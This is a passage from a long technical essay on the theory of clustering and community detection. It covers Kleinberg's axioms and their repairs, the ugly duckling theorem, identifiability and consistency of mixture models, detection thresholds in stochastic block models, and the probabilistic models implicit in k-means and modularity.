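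The k-means objective for a group equals the sum of squared distances over its pairs, divided by its size. The objective for keeping the hundred together falls from 198 to about 100. The objective for splitting them into fifties, with the lone point added to one half, falls from 203 to about 9. So k-means switches from keeping the hundred together to splitting them.

This may not be a mistake, because the hundred points now form two tight clumps and many people would report three groups. Ackerman and Ben-David make the same objection in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, using a data set in six groups. After a change that consistency allows, a partition into three groups looks better than the original six. The change made the original partition no worse, but it improved the three-group partition more, and a consistent method can't switch to it.

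### Scoring partitions instead of returning one

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the demands to a score for partitions. Consistency then requires only that such a change never makes the original partition's score worse. One of their scores, weakest link, divides the longest step needed to get from one point to another within any group by the shortest distance between groups. Lower is better. In the example with the hundred points, keeping the hundred together scores 2/3 both before and after the squeeze, while the partition into three groups (the two fifties and the lone point) improves from 1 to almost 0. The best partition can still change even though the score meets the new consistency demand.

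Ackerman and Ben-David's proof that the three revised demands are compatible has an error. The proof uses another score, relative margin, for which lower is again better. It is computed from one representative point in each group. For every other point, the distance to the nearest representative is divided by the distance to the second nearest, and the score is the average of these ratios. The error arises because a point's nearest representative may belong to a different group. Suppose the partition is AB / C, A and B are 2 apart, and C is 1 from each. The score is 0.5. Moving C to 2 from each worsens the score to 1, although it only increases distances between groups. The theorem still holds, because weakest link meets all three demands.

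They add a fourth demand, that the score must not depend on which point is which. Many scores meet all four demands. Weakest link suits long chains of points, while others suit compact groups around a centre. Kłopotek (2024), in *Wide Gaps and Kleinberg’s Clustering Axioms for k–Means*, objects that this approach puts no requirements on the clustering method. This matters to Kłopotek because, if a method satisfied Kleinberg's consistency, a tester could move the points of a labelled data set in the permitted ways and get a new test set without labelling it again.

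### Weaker versions of consistency

Kleinberg also tried a weaker demand that lets the answer change to a refinement of the old partition, or to one that the old partition refines. According to Kłopotek, this still conflicts with the other two demands, but only because the method must be able to leave every point separate. Without that requirement, single linkage can meet all the remaining demands by linking pairs up to a fixed multiple of the smallest distance.

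In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn require the same answer only if the best number of groups hasn't changed. They define that number as the $k$ for which an objective such as that of k-means drops by the largest proportion from $k-1$ groups to $k$. Single linkage meets this demand along with the other two. K-means can fail to, but it meets all three if each point is more than 5.3 times closer to its own centre than to any other and no group is more than one and a half times as large as another.

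This repair moves the preference into the cost function and the rule for choosing $k$. That rule excludes a single group, so it always reports at least two, even in data with no group structure. Kłopotek adds that a tester usually can't tell in advance whether a change will alter the best number of groups, which makes the demand useless for generating test data.

Kłopotek's own solution keeps Kleinberg's consistency and restricts the data. If every distance between groups exceeds $\sqrt{2Q}$, where $Q$ is the k-means cost of the partition, that partition has the lowest cost and still has the lowest cost after any change that consistency allows. Kłopotek gives the example of twelve numbers in two groups, six from 1.1 to 1.6 and six from 3.1 to 3.6. The cost of this partition is 0.35, so the gap between the groups has to exceed 0.84, and it is 1.5. To meet the same condition, the lone point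 in the earlier example would have to be about 20 units away instead of 3.

The condition gets stricter as the dataset grows. With a hundred copies of each of the twelve numbers, $Q$ rises to 35 and the gap must exceed 8.4, although the groups are as far apart as before. Meeting the condition guarantees consistency, but k-means may also be consistent on data that don't meet it.

*Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering* (Strazzeri and Sánchez-García, 2018) restricts how the distances may change. Under its *monotonic consistency*, a single function $\eta$, which rises at least as fast as its input, determines every new distance. Each distance $x$ between groups becomes $\eta(x)$, and each distance $x$ within a group becomes $\eta^{-1}(x)$. Equal distances within groups therefore stay equal, so the hundred points can't separate into two clumps. If two distances within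 a group differ, the longer one must shrink by at least as much as the shorter one.

They prove that a method can meet this demand together with scale invariance and richness. Their method numbers the points in advance, then links each point to its nearest neighbour if that neighbour has a higher number. A point makes no link if two neighbours tie for nearest. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. If A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, only A makes a link, so A and B form one group and C is on its own. If they are numbered 3, 2 and 1 instead, C links to B and B links to A, which puts all three in one group.

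The method therefore violates Ackerman and Ben-David's fourth demand. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García acknowledge that the numbering is fundamental to the algorithm, and in practice they replace it with information about the points, such as how many links each node has in a network. Their proof shows that the three demands are compatible, but the resulting clustering depends on a numbering that the distances don't supply.

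Kleinberg's theorem also extends to community detection in networks that have distances only along existing links. For a connected network of three or more nodes, no method can satisfy scale invariance and consistency and also be able to return every partition into connected groups.

### Choosing a method by its properties

Ackerman treats the demands as properties that some methods have and others lack, rather than looking for demands that every method should meet. The user decides which properties the task calls for and picks a method that has them. *Weighted Clustering* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem of choosing an algorithm for a specific task "the user's dilemma".

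One such property is locality. Suppose we take some of the groups a method returned and run the method again on only their points, asking for that many groups. A local method returns the same groups. k-means is local, but ratio cut, which focuses on separating groups from one another, is not. Ackerman gives an example in which ratio cut divides four items into A / BC / D, but divides B, C and D on their own into B / CD. Someone who plans to analyse part of a result separately has a reason to avoid ratio cut.

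Clustering methods also differ in how much a few extra points change the result. If a hundred points lie near 0 on a line, a hundred near 5, and one at 20, and we ask for two groups, single linkage puts the point at 20 in one group and all the others in the second. k-means keeps the two large groups separate and adds the extra point to the nearer one, unless that point is beyond about 40. Ackerman proves more generally that when the original data have clear groups, small additions have little effect on k-means results but can radically change those of linkage methods. Isolating the odd point might suit a fraud investigator but probably not a company dividing its customers into two markets.

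Properties can also identify a whole family of methods, such as those that build groups by repeatedly merging the closest pair, under some measure of closeness between groups. Ackerman proves that, when the user supplies $k$, a method belongs to this family exactly when it has four properties. First, the method is local. Second, its groups for smaller $k$ come from merging its groups for larger $k$. Third, moving groups further apart never changes the answer. The fourth is a form of richness, which requires that, given several separate data sets, one can set the distances between them so that the method returns each set as a group.

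Ackerman also looked for properties shared by all eight common methods in the classification, and found three that could serve as axioms. Two are scale invariance and invariance to how the points are labelled. The third is that the method returns any given partition if distances within its groups are short enough and distances between them are long enough. Ackerman notes that a poor method could have all three properties while giving sensible results only when groups are very well separated. The shared properties therefore determine the result in easy cases, but in harder ones the user still has to know which other properties the task requires.

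### The ugly duckling theorem

Kleinberg's theorem takes the distances as given, but someone had to decide which features count towards them and how much. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that this choice is unavoidable too. In his ugly duckling theorem, a predicate is anything that is either true or false of each thing. If all predicates count equally, any two distinguishable things share as many predicates as any other two.

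Take three birds and two features, colour and size:

| | Yellow | Small | Yellow if and only if small |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duckling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second duckling | Yes | No | No |
| Ugly duckling | No | No | Yes |

In the first two columns, the first duckling matches the second on colour and doesn't match the ugly duckling on either. The third column adds no information, because it follows from the other two. But when we count it, every pair of birds matches on exactly one column, so the first duckling is as similar to the ugly duckling as it is to the second.

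In the full theorem, we count every predicate. Two yes-or-no features allow four kinds of bird, and each predicate corresponds to a set of kinds, so there are 16 predicates. A predicate true of two particular kinds can be true or false of each of the other two, so exactly four predicates are true of the first pair. With $n$ kinds the number is $2^{n-2}$, whichever two kinds we compare.

Logic alone doesn't make colour and size a more natural pair of basic predicates than colour and the third column, though the third column may look contrived. We could take "yellow" and the third predicate as basic and define "small" as "yellow if and only if the third predicate is true". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, discusses the theorem alongside the philosopher Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which is true of green things examined before a certain date and of blue things not examined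 by then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit both predicates equally well.

*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) calls it absurd to conclude that all things are equally similar, and shows that this conclusion depends on assuming that every shared predicate is a shared property and that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share. Rejecting either assumption avoids the conclusion but means treating some predicates as more important than others or leaving some out.

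*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving a predicate more weight when a shorter program generates the set of things it is true of. As with Occam's razor, the weights depend on the language the programs are written in. A language with a basic word for the third column and none for "small" could give the third column more weight than size. Watanabe's theorem proves that judging similarity requires weighting some predicates more than others, but it gives no reason to prefer colour and size to any other pair.

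## Proofs about what more data can and cannot settle

With enough data, some of a clustering method's assumptions hardly matter, as statisticians often say of priors, but others still do.

Suppose two analysts estimate the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) population with a standard deviation of 1. One starts with a guess of 0 and the other with a guess of 10, and each gives the guess the weight of one observation. After $n$ observations with average $\bar{x}$, an analyst whose guess was $m$ estimates the mean as

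$$\frac{n\bar{x} + m}{n + 1}$$

The two estimates differ by $10/(n+1)$, which is 5 after one observation and 0.01 after 999. The data overwhelm the prior because the mean is identifiable: given the model, unlimited data would fix it uniquely. Some quantities aren't identifiable. If we can only weigh a jar together with its contents, repeated weighing fixes the total, but the split between jar and contents still depends on the prior. (The representations that neural networks learn without labels raise a similar problem.)

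More data also can't correct the two analysts' shared assumption that the population is Gaussian. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model assumes that three groups have the same mean, but one of them has a different mean. With more data, the posterior for the shared mean concentrates more tightly on a wrong value, even if the analyst supplies the correct probability that each item belongs to each group.

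Data can help choose between models on a list, as in Peixoto's mixture of $M$ models, if the models assign the data different probabilities, but the user still has to write the list.

### Counting Gaussian groups

In a mixture model, each item falls into group $j$ with probability $p_j$, and its measurements then follow that group's distribution $\psi_{\theta_j}$, where $\theta_j$ stands for parameters such as the mean and spread. The whole population has the density

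$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\,\psi_{\theta_j}(x)$$

An analyst who sees only unlabelled items can learn $f$ from enough of them, but may not be able to infer the groups from $f$. For example, if every group is uniform over some interval, one group from 0 to 2 has the same density as two equal groups, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which description is correct.

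Gaussian groups don't have this problem. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, cite a 1968 proof by Yakowitz and Spragins that two different finite sets of weighted Gaussians never add up to the same density. They also cite a 1994 result by Agostino Nobile that if the groups are Gaussian and the prior gives some probability to every number of groups, the posterior concentrates on the true number as the data grow. The weights, means and spreads converge as well. So unlabelled data can determine how many groups there are and what each one looks like, provided the user is right that the groups are Gaussian.

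Even then, some items can end up in the wrong group. If two equally common Gaussian groups have means 2 standard deviations apart, the best possible rule puts the boundary halfway between them and misplaces 16% of the items. More data make the estimate of the boundary more precise but don't reduce the overlap.

### Clusters as regions of high density

The mixture definition isn't the only reasonable one. The means of the same two groups are only 2 standard deviations apart, so their combined density has a single peak, and many people would see one group. Arias-Castro and Coda (2024) raise the same objection in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*.

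In 1975, John Hartigan proposed an alternative that doesn't assume any particular shape. If the density is pictured as the height of a landscape flooded to some level $\lambda$, each island is a cluster. As the water rises, islands shrink and split, so the clusters at all levels form a tree.

A method that builds such a tree from data is Hartigan consistent if the probability that it separates any two islands at the same water level approaches 1 as the data grow. *Beyond Hartigan Consistency* (Eldridge, Belkin and Wang, 2015) reviews which methods qualify. Hartigan proved that single linkage doesn't qualify when the data have more than one dimension, because chains of stray points can join two dense regions too early. Robust single linkage, which ignores points with too few close neighbours at each stage, qualifies.

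Eldridge and colleagues also show that a Hartigan-consistent method can still report false clusters by splitting a single true cluster. They therefore propose a stricter standard based on the highest density level at which two points are still in the same cluster. The method's estimate of that level must approach the true one for all pairs of points. Robust single linkage meets this standard too.

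These results cover a wide range of densities, so they require much less knowledge of the population than Nobile's does, but the user has to accept Hartigan's definition. Arias-Castro and Coda derive it from three requirements: a cluster is connected, it doesn't divide a connected region of constant density, and its surroundings have lower density. k-means can violate all three, but someone dividing a delivery area among drivers may want to split an evenly populated city. The tree also isn't a partition, as *Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow* (2021) points out, so the user has to choose a density level or another rule to get a partition from it.

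The tree depends on how the user measures the data, though less than k-means does. Switching from feet to yards multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere, which leaves the clusters unchanged. But if the density of incomes has two peaks and a researcher replaces each income with its percentile rank, the new density is flat and has only one cluster. Even with unlimited data, the researcher would find two clusters on the first scale and one on the second.

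### Recovering planted groups in a network

The standard test case for networks is the planted partition model, a stochastic block model with $B$ equal-sized groups, one link probability inside groups and another between them. Whether a larger network makes the groups easier to find depends on whether its nodes also have more links.

Efficient algorithms can place every node in its correct group, with a probability that approaches 1, if the mean degree (the average number of links per node) grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of nodes and links are sufficiently more common inside groups than between them. *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* (2017) reports that this is possible for any number of groups. Slower growth would leave some nodes with no links, so their groups could only be guessed. For example, if the mean degree stays at 10, about 45 nodes in a network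 of a million have no links.

In many real networks the mean degree doesn't grow much, since people don't make more friends when their country's population rises. The goal is then to do better than guessing. In 2011, four physicists, Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová, predicted when this is possible. Write $d$ for the mean degree. The share of links that fall inside groups has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B\sqrt{d}}$$

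The first term is the share expected by chance, and the second is the margin required above it. Mathematicians call this the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

| Mean degree | 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 66% | 49% | 38% |
| 100 | 55% | 33% | 19% |

With two groups and a mean degree of 10, the groups are therefore detectable only if an average node has at least 6.6 links inside its own group and at most 3.4 outside it. If it has 6 inside and 4 outside, the groups are real but undetectable, however large the network is.

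About $d^k$ nodes lie $k$ steps away from a given node. Across each link, a neighbour copies the node's group with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise has a random group, so a node $k$ steps away has a group copied from the original node with probability $\lambda^k$ and a random group otherwise. The original group's excess among these nodes is therefore proportional to $d^k\lambda^k$, while random variation in the count is about $\sqrt{d^k}$. The ratio of the two is $(d\lambda^2)^{k/2}$, so the evidence accumulates with distance if $d\lambda^2$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Rewriting $d\lambda^2 > 1$ in terms of the share of links inside groups gives the formula above.

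Adding nodes at the same mean degree doesn't change $d$ or $\lambda$, and each new node's group is also unknown. More links per node do help, since raising the mean degree from 10 to 40 lowers the threshold for two groups from 66% to 58%.

Below the threshold, the prior can determine the result even when the model is exactly right. For two groups, *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) cites a proof that no test can reliably distinguish a network below the threshold from one with no groups. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, prove that with three or four groups and a high enough mean degree, revealing one node's group provides essentially no information about another's, so the probability that the second node is in any particular group stays at its prior value, $1/B$.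 This limit differs from modularity's resolution limit, which comes from the score rather than from a lack of information.

### Which algorithms the threshold limits

| Number of groups | Below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | No algorithm does better than guessing |
| 3 or 4 | The same, if the mean degree is above some constant |
| 5 or more, fixed as the network grows | Slow algorithms can succeed in some cases, but no efficient one is known |
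| Well above the square root of the number of nodes | An efficient algorithm can succeed |

Mossel and colleagues leave the question open for three or four groups at some low mean degrees. Earlier work had shown that detection below the threshold is possible with four groups and a low mean degree when two nodes are more likely to be linked if they belong to different groups. Groups of unequal size can also be detectable below the threshold.

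For five or more groups, the slow algorithms search through the possible partitions. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, and *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) both treat it as established that these algorithms succeed with five or more groups. Mossel and colleagues are more cautious, citing network proofs that cover 11 or more groups when links are more likely within groups, and five or more when links are more likely between them. Their own proof covers five or more groups in both cases, but it concerns group labels passed down a branching tree, which resembles a network only close to a single node.

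The claim that efficient algorithms fail there has also not been proved. Chin and colleagues consider algorithms that compute a polynomial from the presence or absence of each link, such as counting triangles, which has degree 3 because each term multiplies three links. They prove that such polynomials fail below the threshold, even at degrees that grow as a small power of the network's size, provided there are well under $\sqrt{n}$ groups in a network of $n$ nodes. Many of the best efficient algorithms for similar problems amount to low-degree polynomials, so this failure suggests that other efficient algorithms fail too. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, reaches the same threshold by a simpler argument that assumes this heuristic is right for a related testing problem, but acknowledges that the general conjecture behind it has counterexamples.

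Chin and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that works below the usual threshold when a network of $n$ nodes has well over $\sqrt{n}$ groups (for 10,000 nodes, well over 100). The algorithm counts walks that never go straight back along the link they just used. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities (II)* (2025) also gives a way to recover groups in this range, by counting other small patterns of links.

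### A prior that keeps adding small groups

Nobile's result requires a prior on the number of groups. Many researchers instead use a Dirichlet process mixture, which allows infinitely many groups in the population, and count how many appear in the data. Under its prior, each new item joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of groups under the prior is 7.5 for a thousand items and 14.4 for a million.

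Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, apply a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single Gaussian with known spread, so the correct answer is one group. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that all $n$ items are together is $1/n$. Each partition that separates one item from the rest is much less probable, but there are $n$ of them, and their total probability is $1/(n-1)$. For 100 items, these partitions have a total prior probability of 1/99, compared with 1/100 for the single group.

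Separating one item typically makes the data less probable, but only by a factor that doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. The partitions that separate one item are therefore enough to limit the posterior probability of a single group to about 74%. Partitions that separate two items, three items and so on add further terms in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit, so the posterior probability of the correct answer falls to 0.

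Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extend the argument to many other group shapes and a wider family of priors. For these, they prove only that the probability of the true number of groups doesn't converge to 1. When they simulated data from four Gaussian groups, a typical result had four large groups and a few tiny extra ones.

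*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that this is typical. If the data come from $K$ groups of the assumed shape, the posterior matches each true group to one large group. The share of items outside the $K$ largest groups shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ or faster, to around one in a thousand for a million items. But when $\alpha$ is large enough, the number of groups keeps growing in proportion to $\alpha \log n$, as it does under the prior. Ascolani concludes that the data determine the result down to a precision of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the prior largely determines anything finer. The number of groups depends on this finer detail, because a group of one item adds as much to the count as a group of half a million.

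The error therefore matters more to a biologist counting populations than to someone who only needs the main groups. It also depends on details of the prior. Miller and Harrison suspected that the error could persist if the user put a prior on $\alpha$ instead of fixing it, but Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that doing so can restore the correct count for a class of mixtures. Two analysts who assume the same group shapes and have the same unlimited data can thus reach different numbers of groups if one fixes $\alpha$ and the other puts a prior on it.

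### One skewed population fitted by Gaussians

All of these results assume that the model has the right shape for each group. Cai and colleagues drop this assumption from Nobile's result. They prove that if the true density isn't exactly a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as one likes, the posterior probability of every finite number of groups goes to 0 as the data grow, so the inferred number of groups increases without bound.

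If waiting times at a clinic follow an exponential distribution, short waits are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. The patients form one population with a skewed distribution. A single Gaussian with the same mean and spread gives 16% of patients a negative waiting time. Describing the data with this Gaussian takes 0.6 bits more per patient than with the true distribution, or 60 bits more for 100 patients. A second Gaussian requires three more numbers (a mean, a spread and a weight), which by a standard approximation add $1.5\log_2 n$ bits, or 10 bits for 100 patients. Adding it therefore shortens the total description if it removes more than a sixth of the 60 extra bits.

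The same comparison applies to every later Gaussian. Suppose the next one would save only 0.001 bits per patient. With 1,000 patients it saves 1 bit but requires 15, so the analyst leaves it out. With 100,000 patients it saves 100 bits and requires 25, so the analyst includes it. The saving grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the bits required grow only with the logarithm of that number. Since no finite number of Gaussians reproduces the skewed shape exactly, adding another always becomes worthwhile with enough data.

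The proof by Cai and colleagues follows the same logic. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on densities closer and closer to the true one. For any fixed $k$, mixtures of at most $k$ Gaussians can't get closer to the true density than some minimum distance, so their posterior probability goes to zero. The estimated density is right, but reading each Gaussian as a group is a mistake. Setting an upper limit on the number of Gaussians doesn't help, because the posterior then typically concentrates on that limit.

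Cai and colleagues also ran the model on samples of up to 10,000 simulated points. The posterior settled on the right number of groups when the data came from one or two Gaussians, but the number kept rising with sample size when the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. It also rose when 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and 1% from a Laplace distribution. That 1% was centred well away from the rest, so a third group would be reasonable, and only growth beyond three is an error. On gene activity in mouse brain cells, the model found the recorded number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells and more types in larger samples. Some of the extra types could be real subtypes, but a biologist with 100 cells and one with 3,000 would still report different numbers from the same tissue.

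Assuming a slightly wrong shape for the groups can also produce the wrong number of them in small samples. In *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025), several methods found five groups in 1,000 points from four Gaussians, because the model didn't allow a group to stretch diagonally. In *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), a standard Gaussian model found five groups where there were three. A version that penalises distant points less found all three, once the researchers had discarded any group with a tenth of the data or less. The same cutoff would have removed a real group from the four-Gaussian data, where the smallest has 1% of the points.

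Another remedy is to let each group be a small mixture of Gaussians. According to *CliPS* (2026), this makes the results considerably more robust to a wrong assumption about the groups' shape. A few Gaussians could then describe the clinic's waiting times and still count as one group. But if a group can have any shape, the number of groups is no longer identifiable. Two well-separated Gaussians could be two groups or one group with two peaks, and both descriptions would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

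## Derivations of the models hidden in common methods

Unlike a Gaussian mixture, k-means, single linkage and modularity come with no explicit description of what a group looks like. But we can often derive one from a method's objective function, by finding a model of the data under which the method returns the most probable partition. This model helps predict which groups the method will find and which it will miss.

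### The Gaussian model behind k-means

Take a Gaussian mixture in which all $k$ groups have the same probability, $1/k$, and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives this as the generative model of k-means. With $n$ items and $m$ coordinates, the probability of all the positions together with their groups is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\,(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-m/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \mu_{c_i}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

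Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

$$n\ln k + \frac{nm}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - \mu_{c_i}\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the same for every partition, and the third is the k-means objective divided by $2\sigma^2$. The most probable partition is therefore the one that minimizes this objective, whatever $\sigma$ is. Demidenko (2018), in *The next‐generation K‐means algorithm*, shows that this also holds if the user estimates $\sigma$ along with the partition.

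For the four points at the corners of the rectangle, if $\sigma$ is 1 foot, the left/right split is about 12 times ($e^{2.5}$) as probable as the top/bottom split. Recording the width in yards amounts to assuming that groups spread three times as far horizontally as vertically, which makes top/bottom 4.5 times as probable as left/right.

Demidenko's derivation shows that k-means gives the most probable answer when the model of normally distributed data with equal variances is right. It doesn't support his conclusion that k-means is applicable only to such data, because k-means can also find the correct groups when the model is wrong, if they are far enough apart. How far apart they must be depends on the sum of squared distances to the cluster centers, which k-means minimizes. Cutting a Gaussian group with standard deviation $s$ in half lowers this sum by about $0.64s^2$ per item in the group.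 If that lowers the sum more than keeping two other groups separate does, k-means cuts the first group and merges the other two.

| Groups in the data | k-means prefers a wrong partition if |
|---|---|
| Three of equal size, one of them wide, with standard deviation $s$ | The centres of the two narrow groups are less than $1.1s$ apart |
| Three with the same standard deviation $s$, containing 69%, 29% and 2% of the items | The centres of the two smaller groups are less than $4.8s$ apart |
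| Two parallel elongated groups of equal size, with standard deviation $s$ along their length | Their centres are less than $1.6s$ apart |

In the first case it doesn't matter how narrow the other two groups are, so k-means can merge groups that are visibly separate. Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016), in *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, ran k-means on artificial data with three visible groups. The normalized mutual information between its clusters and the correct partition was 0.57 when the groups had different widths, 0.48 when they had the sizes in the second row, and 0.56 when they were elongated. A method that fits the size and shape of each group scored at least 0.97 on all three data sets. However, k-means scored 1.00 on another set of elongated groups.

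The bias towards equal sizes comes from the $1/k$. If each group had its own probability $w_j$, every item in group $j$ would add $-\ln w_j$ to the total, which is smaller for larger groups. Suppose 90% of the items come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and 10% from one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary between them is at 2.5, but k-means puts it at about 1.7. About 30% of the items k-means assigns to the smaller group then come from the Gaussian centred on 0, compared with 5% under the best boundary. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013) traces the bias to the same source and notes that a weighted version of k-means removes it.

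*Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) warns that all the groups k-means returns can be meaningless if even one is extremely small or large. It proposes requiring a minimum group size, which is another assumption. Changing the distance measure can also replace one bias with another. *Kernel clustering* (2017) shows that kernel k-means, a popular variant, favours small, dense clumps when only very close points count as similar.

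k-means also assigns each item wholly to one group. A mixture model gives each item a probability of belonging to each group, and the usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), uses these probabilities as weights when it recomputes the means. Raykov and colleagues show that as the assumed variance shrinks to zero, the probabilities go to 0 or 1 and EM turns into Lloyd's algorithm. Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*, therefore treat k-means as a mixture model that assumes far too small a variance. They prove that when groups overlap, its centres are wrong and more data don't correct them. For two equal groups with means 2 standard deviations apart, k-means puts the centres 2.3 apart, because it gives each group the other's stray items on its own side of the boundary and takes away the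 group's strays on the far side. With means 6 standard deviations apart, the error is less than 0.1%.

One experiment used ten million copies of two portraits, with so much noise that no single copy was recognisable. EM recovered both portraits, while k-means returned what looked like noise. The groups were spherical Gaussians of equal size and variance, so the hard assignments in k-means alone caused the failure. Assuming too large a variance causes a different error, in which the two estimated centres merge. This happens once the assumed variance exceeds the total variance of the data along the line between the true centres.

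### Single linkage, DBSCAN and spectral clustering

Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering: What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners Are Doing Wrong*, points out that single linkage does not penalize groups whose members are very far apart or groups of very unequal size. In effect, the method assumes that gaps separate the groups, with no stray points to form a chain across them.

DBSCAN requires a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point is dense if it has at least that many neighbours within the radius. Dense points within the radius of each other join the same group, and points with no dense point within the radius count as noise. The groups correspond to Hartigan's islands at a single water level, so DBSCAN assumes that one density separates every group from its surroundings. On a map of houses, a density low enough to pick out a village might join two cities through their suburbs.

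Spectral clustering divides a network using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from its links. Newman (2013), in *Community detection and graph partitioning*, relates it to a stochastic block model with two groups and known link rates. Apart from constants, the log-likelihood of a partition is

$$-m_{\text{out}} + \gamma\, n_1 n_2$$

where $m_{\text{out}}$ is the number of links between the groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their sizes, and $\gamma$ depends on the link rates. The product $n_1 n_2$ is largest when the groups are equal. Without it, the best partition would put every node in one group and cut no links. Ratio cut, which a standard form of spectral clustering approximates, minimises $m_{\text{out}}/(n_1 n_2)$ instead. It also favours few links between groups and equal sizes, but in a different balance.

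### From a score to a model

Peixoto and Kirkley's procedure finds an implicit model for any community detection method. A score-based method returns the partition $b$ with the highest score $W(A,b)$ for a network $A$, while a Bayesian method returns the partition with the highest posterior probability $P(b|A)$. The two methods always return the same partition if the joint probability $P(A,b)$ increases with the score.

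Many distributions have this property. Peixoto and Kirkley choose one by the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions with a given average score, take the most spread-out one, because any other would add assumptions that the score doesn't contain. The result is

$$P(A,b) = \frac{e^{\beta W(A,b)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly probability increases with the score. Dividing by $Z(\beta)$, the sum of $e^{\beta W}$ over all networks and partitions, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0, all pairs of a network and a partition are equally probable, as in the no free lunch theorem. For any positive $\beta$, the most probable partition of a network is the one with the highest score. The k-means derivation has the same form, with the negative of the cost as the score and $1/(2\sigma^2)$ as $\beta$. If a score is already the logarithm of a model's joint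 probability $P(A,b)$, setting $\beta$ to 1 gives back that model.

The procedure can also handle methods without a score. If an algorithm gives different answers on different runs, one can run it many times and use the frequency of each partition as its probability. If it always gives the same answer for a network, one can score every other partition by its distance from that answer.

A score used in this way only compares partitions of the same network, so it doesn't determine how probable each network is. Multiplying $P(A,b)$ by any factor $e^{f(A)}$ that depends only on the network, then rescaling, gives the same posterior $P(b|A)$. Maximum entropy makes $f$ constant, but the model then tends to generate networks with far more links than real ones. Peixoto and Kirkley therefore add a uniform prior on the number of links, and in another version they also match the number of links at each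 node. These additions shorten the description of real networks without changing which partition is best.

They argue that $f$ can't significantly alter the community structure of the generated networks, because it doesn't depend on the partition. That holds for the partitions of any one network, but $f$ can still change the overall mix of partitions across networks. If $f$ allows only networks made of two dense groups, and $\beta$ is large, nearly all the generated partitions have two groups. So any prior the procedure gives on the number of groups depends partly on the choice of $f$.

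### Counting networks with the same score

The description length is $-\ln P(A,b)$, in units of about 1.44 bits, and calculating it requires $Z$. There are far too many networks and partitions to add up one by one, but all pairs with the same score contribute equally. It is enough to know $\Xi(W)$, the number of pairs with score $W$:

$$\text{description length} = -\beta W(A,b) + \ln \sum_{W'} \Xi(W')\, e^{\beta W'}$$

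For a large network, minimizing this length over $\beta$ gives approximately $\ln \Xi(W)$, the length of a message that picks out one pair from all those with the same score. A high score is therefore evidence of groups only if few pairs reach it.

The two joined triangles form a network small enough for an exact count. Six nodes and seven links allow 6,435 networks, and each can be partitioned in 203 ways, which gives about 1.3 million pairs of a network and a partition. Only 90 pairs reach the triangles' modularity of 0.36, the highest possible, because there are ten ways to divide six nodes into threes and nine places for the link between them. Picking one of 90 pairs takes 6.5 bits, while picking one of 6,435 networks takes 12.7 bits, so the division into triangles compresses the network. Putting all six nodes in one group gives every network a modularity of 0, so at least 6,435 pairs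 have that score and picking one takes at least 12.7 bits.

For large networks, Peixoto and Kirkley replace the exact count with formulas. These apply to modularity and the many other scores that depend only on group sizes and the numbers of links within and between groups. For modularity, they count only partitions into equal-sized groups. This makes the description length slightly too short, so any error favours modularity.

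### What modularity assumes

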